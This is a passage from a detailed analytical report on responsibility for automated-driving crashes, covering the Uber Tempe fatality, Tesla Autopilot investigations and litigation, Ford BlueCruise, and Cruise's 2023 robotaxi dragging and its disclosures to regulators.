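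The remaining person now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, although Uber limited this to one or two touches while the car was moving. Vasquez had last used the tablet 19 minutes before the crash, so it did not distract her. The lack of a second person mattered more that night. The NTSB noted that a colleague might have spotted the danger, and that having one in the car would have reminded the driver of her duties. Uber also encouraged safety drivers to report each other for breaking rules, but a driver working alone had no colleague in the car to see her using a phone.

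The cabin cameras were the remaining safeguard. Uber said managers spot-checked the video, but admitted they did so infrequently and usually after somebody had reported a problem. Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it could not tell investigators how often managers had looked.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its disciplinary policy made dismissal the penalty for using a phone while operating a vehicle. Nobody can calculate how common the practice was without knowing how much video the managers watched. But managers who found 18 cases while seldom looking had good reason to suspect that there were more.

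Vasquez was not one of the 18. No colleague had reported her, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had watched video of her driving before the crash. Uber rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without knowing whether she watched the road.

### Safety culture and the safety management system

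The NTSB attributed Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and competences that shape how an organisation manages safety. Investigators cannot observe a culture directly, so they compared Uber's practices with a safety management system, an organisation-wide procedure for managing risk that is well established in aviation. A ban on phones illustrates what each of the system's four parts does.

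A safety policy sets rules and assigns responsibility for them. Uber had the ban, but no safety plan, safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without any background in safety management. The same person was responsible for keeping the test cars running and for judging whether they should run. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber instead encouraged engineers and drivers to follow company values, one of which was "a bias for action and accountability".

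Safety risk management identifies what could go wrong and adds or changes protections. For a phone ban, it means working out what will happen when a driver uses a phone anyway. Uber had left several technical problems to the driver, who was expected to deal with jaywalkers, emergencies that needed hard braking, and any hazard that the Volvo's own brakes might have handled. Each decision had a reason, and the NTSB accepted that briefly withholding the brakes could make technical sense. But each one made Uber more dependent on the driver's attention, and in late 2017 the company also stopped putting a second person in the car with her. Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing the combined effect of these decisions.

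Safety assurance means checking whether the protections still work. Uber probably failed worst at this, because it already owned the cameras it needed. Its drug-testing policy had the same weakness. The policy required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene that night. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or tiredness had affected her, but it cited the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

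Safety promotion covers training and communication. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included emergencies on a closed course. The NTSB criticised the company for putting the phone rule in a general booklet that drivers did not sign for. This is the least convincing of its criticisms as an explanation of the crash. Uber went over the rule with new drivers in their first week, and Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Vasquez knew about it, so signing for the booklet would probably not have stopped her from breaking the rule.

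Arizona's government did not make up for these gaps. It required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The governor set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice and that the state had collected no safety information from the companies about their operations.

### What changed before testing resumed

Uber stopped testing on public roads in all its locations the day after the crash. On 26 March Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber then reviewed its own safety practices and commissioned an outside review. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its offices in Pittsburgh, having made these changes:

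| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| People in the car | One | Two, with the passenger entering the notes |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's system drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Withheld for one second, and never used only to soften a crash | Immediate, and used even if it can only soften a crash |
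| Change of classification | Earlier positions discarded | Earlier positions kept |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Crossing treated as a possible goal |
| Checks on the driver | Occasional review of video | A camera sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and alerts a supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A safety department separate from development and testing |

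The changes to the braking and the software are the most valuable because they work even when the driver isn't looking. They also suggest that Uber could have kept the Volvo's automatic braking on from the start. Its engineers needed nine months at most to move their own radars to another frequency, which removed the interference, and to work out with Volvo which system should have priority.

Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. However, the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle a hazard they had not thought of. Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased since it stopped withholding the brakes. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so it had not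 shown that the same would be true at 45 mph.

The old camera had only recorded Vasquez looking down, including for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the first lap. The new system would have detected this and alerted her supervisor more than 20 minutes before the crash, but it still depends on a supervisor to act on the alerts.

Uber also began having drivers agree to separate policies on phone use and discipline, and it let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. It expected to take until 2024 to complete a full safety management system. The NTSB said that the changes in supervision and risk management "begin to address" the deficiencies, and recommended that Uber complete the safety management system.

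Pennsylvania published its first guidance on testing in July 2018, and officials there told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced it. Companies seeking a state permit to test above 25 mph had to use two people or give a lone driver extra training. The city of Tempe put rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the median that had looked like a place to cross. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

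### The prosecution

The county attorney for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest from earlier work with Uber, so the office sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County for a decision on charges. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further explanation. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after the letter.

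Polk recommended that the Tempe police investigate the driver, Vasquez, further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Because Uber was no longer a suspect, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, and the case went back to its prosecutors. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020.

The case ended on 28 July 2023, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

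LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. This was not quite true after Uber gave her the tagger's work as well. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, and that putting her in the car without a colleague had made a crash a matter of time. He asked for six months of unsupervised probation.

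Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona, closed its Tempe operation and laid Vasquez off, but it faced no criminal charge. Only Vasquez was convicted, an outcome that largely fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

### A broken rule or a badly designed job

The case against Vasquez is strong. Her account with a video service streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., the whole time she was on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where the NTSB concluded she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Company rules prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from watching video.

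Her account changed. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not been using it. In 2023 her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, this version was never tested at trial.

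The case against Uber starts with the operator having driven the same loop in automated mode 73 times. Research had shown for decades that people stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had one person watch the system for hours at a time, at night, and relied on her to stop the car in emergencies where its software would not brake. The company had already caught 18 other drivers with phones. By Thompson's standard, its managers cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

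Vasquez's distraction was partly planned, which is the main difficulty for Uber's critics. Cabin video shows her taking a phone from her backpack and placing it low in the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive began, and the show was already playing when she reached the road. Her attention did not simply fade, as it did for the people in Mackworth's clock test. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate and as "a typical effect of automation complacency". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but both can be right if months of uneventful laps had made watching television in the driver's seat seem safe. That is an inference about her state of mind, however, and many drivers with similar experience may have kept to the rule.

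Vasquez bears some responsibility for breaking the phone rule, because she could have obeyed it even if nobody could have watched the road perfectly for a whole shift. Uber was still responsible for what would happen when somebody broke the rule, and it had the time, staff and records to work that out in advance.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight. Toxicology tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which the NTSB thought might have impaired her judgement.

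By regulation, the NTSB does not assign fault, so "probable cause" does not mean that someone deserves blame. The report does not define the term. It finds that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, which is the closest it comes to explaining why the NTSB chose Vasquez.

By the same reasoning, the crash had other causes. Uber had turned off the Volvo's automatic braking, and in 17 of 20 simulations with it on, the car avoided Herzberg. Uber's simulation also suggests that the car would have stopped for her if its software had worked as it did six months later. Asking what would have prevented the crash therefore cannot explain why one failure is the cause and the others only contributed.

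Green thinks the NTSB followed a tradition in transport safety of treating the last event before an accident as its probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. He objects that it did so inconsistently. Herzberg's crossing and the software's withholding of the brakes were also among the last events, but the NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor and left the withheld braking out of its statement of causes. He also finds it contradictory to explain at length that people cannot monitor reliable automation and then name a person's failure to do so as the cause. In his view, Uber and Herzberg both had far more opportunity to prevent the death than Vasquez did.

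Some of Green's criticism is unfair. He says the car should have prompted Vasquez to take over in good time, as a Level 3 system would. But Uber had told its safety drivers to watch for hazards themselves, and the NTSB considered the system an attempt at Level 4. The board also covered the software's faults prominently in its findings, though it left them out of its one-sentence statement of the cause. In its recommendations, the board did not treat the crash as one person's mistake. It addressed all six to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber.

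Far more people read the statement of probable cause than the findings. When Vasquez pleaded guilty, LAist reported that the NTSB had found her failure to watch the road to be "the main cause of the crash", and mentioned the company's failures later, as contributing factors. That is a natural reading of the board's wording, regardless of its regulations on blame.

The NTSB has changed such a finding before. Green recounts that after two aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978, the board named the pilots' behaviour as the probable cause, while one dissenter blamed the air traffic control system. Ten years later, the board agreed with the dissenter in a new report. In the Tempe case, the board's evidence would have supported a joint cause from the beginning. The driver was not watching the road, and Uber had designed the car to rely on her but had given nobody the job of checking on her.

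## Tesla Autopilot and the customer as supervisor

Uber hired its safety drivers, trained them for at least three weeks and could dismiss them for using a phone. Tesla gives much the same job to anyone who buys one of its cars. Its driver assistance system, Autopilot, has two parts: cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the customer must watch the road throughout. Full Self-Driving, a more capable package that Tesla sells separately, also drives on city streets, but the customer must still supervise it.

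### How the customer takes on the job

Tesla customers accept the role of supervisor on the car's touchscreen. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), from a lawsuit over a fatal crash, describes the procedure in a 2019 Model S. Drivers enabled Autosteer while parked. Each time they engaged it afterwards, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. According to the owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". The procedure did not check that drivers had read the manual, and the software did not enforce its restrictions, so they could turn Autopilot on along a two-lane country road.

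Tesla also made public statements that undercut these warnings. In one video, it stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that by 2020 at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers evidently knew it couldn't, but a driver can know this and still expect the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

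Autopilot originally checked attention by measuring torque, the twisting force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it showed a warning and then sounded chimes. A driver who ignored enough of these alerts got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot, but could get it back by stopping, putting the car in Park and setting off again. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can easily keep one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. In 2021, in cars with a cabin camera, Tesla also began using it to check where the driver was looking.

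### Williston, Culver City and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

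In January 2018, a commuter was using Autopilot in a carpool lane in Culver City, California. He told investigators that he was drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand on his knee and touching the wheel. When the vehicle ahead moved over to avoid a parked fire engine, his car accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph (50 km/h). He reported no injuries. The NTSB again found that the driver had been inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot, and this time it included Autopilot's design in the probable cause.

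Two months later, on a motorway in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a concrete barrier's crash cushion. The driver, 38, died. He had probably been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB named the system's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause, and Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. The state had not repaired the cushion after an earlier crash, and the driver would probably have survived if it had, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*.

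The board was harder on the manufacturer in the two California cases than on Uber, whose failures it listed only as contributing factors. It did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a customer has no employer to supervise him, so the car's design is the only check on his behaviour.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether the driver is engaged. It had no power to make them comply. Two years later, Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had not replied, while the board had rated the other companies' responses acceptable. Tesla has since argued that NHTSA, the regulator, rejected the recommendations in 2020.

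### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA opened its own inquiry in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had found that drivers could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, and that Autopilot typically stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

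NHTSA closed its investigation with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers 956 reported crashes. Investigators excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car lost traction, for instance on a wet road. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering accidentally. In the other 211, the front of the car hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. All 14 deaths occurred in these 211 crashes.

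For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, compared with the 2 to 4 seconds available in Tempe. The investigators could also tell from the cars' records how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82 per cent of them, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

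The drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's own checks on their attention, so the car treated them as supervising when, in any ordinary sense, they were not. NHTSA had data only on crashes, so its figures cannot show how often drivers noticed a hazard and took over in time. But they do show that the checks failed to detect inattention before these crashes.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would do much of the driving. Autopilot resisted a driver who tried to adjust the steering, and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves, so they did not discourage the driver from helping with the steering. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not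 in control.

### A recall by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model equipped with Autosteer. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, Tesla maintained that the driver is responsible for the car's movement at all times. It conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

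Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer. Tesla still let drivers use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for.

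By January 2026 Tesla had installed the new software in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a second investigation into that question on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and worrying results from the agency's own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

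NHTSA also told Tesla in its letter that, with the camera covered, testers could not find any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because nobody can tell whether 20 was fewer than before without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result from this second inquiry.

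The 467 crashes exclude another 75, one of them fatal, that involved test versions of Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, a stage that usually comes before any recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The same article reports that NHTSA closed an inquiry into a feature for moving the car remotely, because the incidents were few and minor and Tesla had updated the software. Regulators can therefore accept a software update as sufficient, but with Autopilot they had to ask whether the update changed what drivers did.

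### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached for it. McGee went through the stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

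McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact with only a visual alert, which McGee would not have seen because he was looking at the floor.

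Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for, monitored the driver's hands instead of his attention, and did not brake for objects outside its lane. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

Their best evidence was McGee's record. In the three months he had owned the car, he had 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, put the car in Park and set off again with Autopilot on. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this and did little about it, whereas Uber, though lax, retrained or dismissed the drivers it caught with phones.

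Tesla (2025) made its fullest case in a motion after the trial. It said McGee was speeding in the dark, looking away from the road, with his foot on the accelerator, and that he "neither read nor followed" the warnings. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified one with all the features they wanted. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing manufacturers for this would discourage them from offering such features.

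Much of Tesla's case is strong. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and one conceded having no data showing that the name confused drivers. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. There was no evidence that he had seen Tesla's video or heard Musk's claims. But he understood the software less well than his duty, since he also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

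Tesla's argument about the warnings partly weakens its own case, because if McGee never read them, they cannot have prepared him to supervise the car, however clear they were. General Motors' Super Cruise also weakens the comparison with other cars. It had been on sale since 2017, the year the NTSB made its recommendations, and it used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped motorways.

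It is harder to say whether either feature would have prevented this crash. If Autopilot had been restricted to motorways, McGee would have been steering for himself, which might have made him less willing to reach for the phone, though he might have reached for it anyway. His long record of strikeouts makes it clearer how a suspension could have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented it, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autopilot that day.

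### How 33 per cent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, Reuters (2025) reported, and Tesla owes only its share of that. The judgment does not require McGee to pay the rest because he was not a defendant. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

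| | Jury's valuation | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

The $59 million is calculated from the estate's $19.5 million. The court papers mostly match the press reports, except for two figures in Tesla's motion. A heading lists Tesla's share of compensatory damages as $42.3 million, and the motion lists damages for Benavides as $35 million, which is too low to fit the other figures unless it leaves out part of the estate's award.

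Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant, and the jury's division of fault did not reduce them. They make up 82 per cent of what Tesla owes, so most of the money depends on whether its conduct deserved punishment. Tesla argues that Florida law allows punitive damages only for something close to a reckless disregard for life, and that a state appeals court rejected them on nearly identical evidence in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, earlier in 2025. It also argues that, if the verdict on liability stands, a Florida statute caps punitive damages at three times the company's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

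Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

On 9 July several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked for a reversal. The coalition objects to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

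Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the result as a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. But this was only one jury, and it put most of the blame on the driver. Participants in the hospital experiments also blamed designers once they had heard what the designers did, and a long civil trial gives jurors that information.

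### When only the driver is on trial

A California criminal court treated a similar crash very differently. In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

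The Florida jurors could give Tesla a third of the blame because civil law allowed them to divide it. In *People v. Riad*, the court had to decide only whether the one defendant had committed a crime, and his plea meant no jury considered Autopilot's design. As in the Vasquez case, only the person behind the wheel was convicted. Some laws now protect users of automated driving systems from prosecution, but not drivers using a Level 2 system, because they are still legally driving.

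### Tesla's claimed safety record

Tesla has long published figures showing that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on than without it. If Autopilot prevents many more crashes than it causes, that benefit could outweigh the deaths NHTSA counted.

Tesla's crash figures do not establish that Autopilot makes driving safer. NHTSA found that Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes police record. Comparing Tesla's count with police statistics would therefore make its cars look far too safe. Tesla's comparison of its own cars with and without Autopilot is more reliable, because it counts crashes the same way for both. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and they may switch it off when conditions get difficult. A fair test would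 compare similar cars on similar roads.

Even proof that Autopilot saves lives would not settle whether Tesla should monitor drivers more closely. Tesla could do so and still keep Autopilot's help with steering and braking, so to defend the weak monitoring, it would have to show that the weak monitoring itself saved lives.

### Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise has both of the safeguards that the NTSB recommended after Williston. It works only on mapped stretches of motorway, and because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, it uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. It should therefore avoid the problem if weak monitoring and unrestricted use were the only causes.

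In February and March 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. The NTSB investigated both crashes, which closely resemble the frontal crashes in NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot. Drivers rarely encounter a stationary car on a dark motorway and have little time to recognise it.

Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise is safer than Autopilot, because that comparison requires knowing how far people drive with each system. They do show that fatal crashes of this type can happen even when a company restricts where its system works and monitors the driver's eyes. NHTSA criticized Tesla as an outlier for how poorly it compensated for drivers' inattention. Ford compensated better, but it also relied on the customer to notice within seconds that the car was not going to stop.

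## The Cruise crash in San Francisco and what regulators were told, 2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, whereas Uber and Tesla relied on a person there to catch the software's mistakes. It had offered driverless rides in the city since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022. Contractors in Arizona worked as remote assistants, but nobody watched each car continuously.

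On 2 October 2023 another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to analyse the crash and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what its staff had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) submitted the law firm's report to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, with a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis as an appendix.

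### Two collisions and a second movement

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both firms in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). In his account, the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at about 9:29 p.m. After the light changed and both set off, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

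| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| -5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| -2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| -2.0 | | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| -0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| -0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
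| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | | It sets off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but it took about half a second to respond. Exponent thought a human driver could not have reacted fast enough either, though some would have braked or swerved. Cruise wrote in its online summary of the findings that its car "unavoidably struck her". That may be fair by the standard of an ordinary driver, but a company that promotes its cars as better than human should hold them to a higher standard.

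Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether the two might hit each other. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

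### Why the software moved again

The software's response to a collision depended on how it classified the collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. A correct classification would have led to an emergency stop. Pulling over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash.

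The software classified the impact based on where it had last tracked the woman. By then she was so close to the bumper that the car's body blocked much of the view from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A mapping error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person.

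The car was stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. They could not have prevented the dragging from starting, because the software moved the car without their input. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

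The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of accident Kroll and colleagues describe, in which every component works as specified. Koopman suspects that Cruise made its cars quick to clear the road because stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. Clearing the road quickly does leave less time to check that it is safe to move. He recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for a remote assistant and not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it.

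### How the news travelled inside Cruise

Contractors were the first to know what had happened. According to notes from an internal interview, one remote assistant described the pedestrian being "flung onto hood", with audible bumps, and another saw the car pull over. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He took more than 100 photos and videos, but Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting them to the usual chat channel. He believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 a.m.

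Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor and raised it to the top severity rating about two hours after it happened. The car had recorded a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., when it had finished uploading all the car's other data.

Cruise's director of systems integrity used the remote assistance data to work out what had happened, and at 3:45 a.m. he posted his findings in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where they discussed the dragging. During the meeting, the chief operating officer messaged the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and five other leaders.

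Even then, some of the people about to brief officials did not know about the dragging. The chief legal officer said he was unaware of it when he went into an 11:30 a.m. meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Two of the four employees who met city agencies that afternoon learned of it by watching the video with the officials. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Hundreds of people took part in the response, but none was responsible for making sure that whoever spoke to a regulator had the facts.

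### "The video speaks for itself"

Cruise contacted the authorities within hours. Its staff planned to describe the crash briefly, play the full video and wait for questions.

| Audience on 3 October | The full video | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played, with connection problems | None |
| NHTSA | Cut out during the meeting; Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. | None |
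| DMV | Disputed; Cruise uploaded a copy on 13 October | None |
| CPUC, by telephone | Cruise says it offered to play it, and the CPUC's analyst denies this; Cruise sent a copy on 19 October | None |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Played clearly, as many as six times | Yes, after officials asked |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue", and staff prepared an answer in case it came up. The engineer proposed saying that the car was allowed to pull over because remote assistants had classed the crash as a minor collision. This got the order of events wrong, because the car set off before any assistant had connected.

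In an email that morning, before the meeting, NHTSA had asked Cruise how the car was controlled "following impact" and whether the system or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise therefore had written questions to answer, whether or not anyone repeated them in the meeting.

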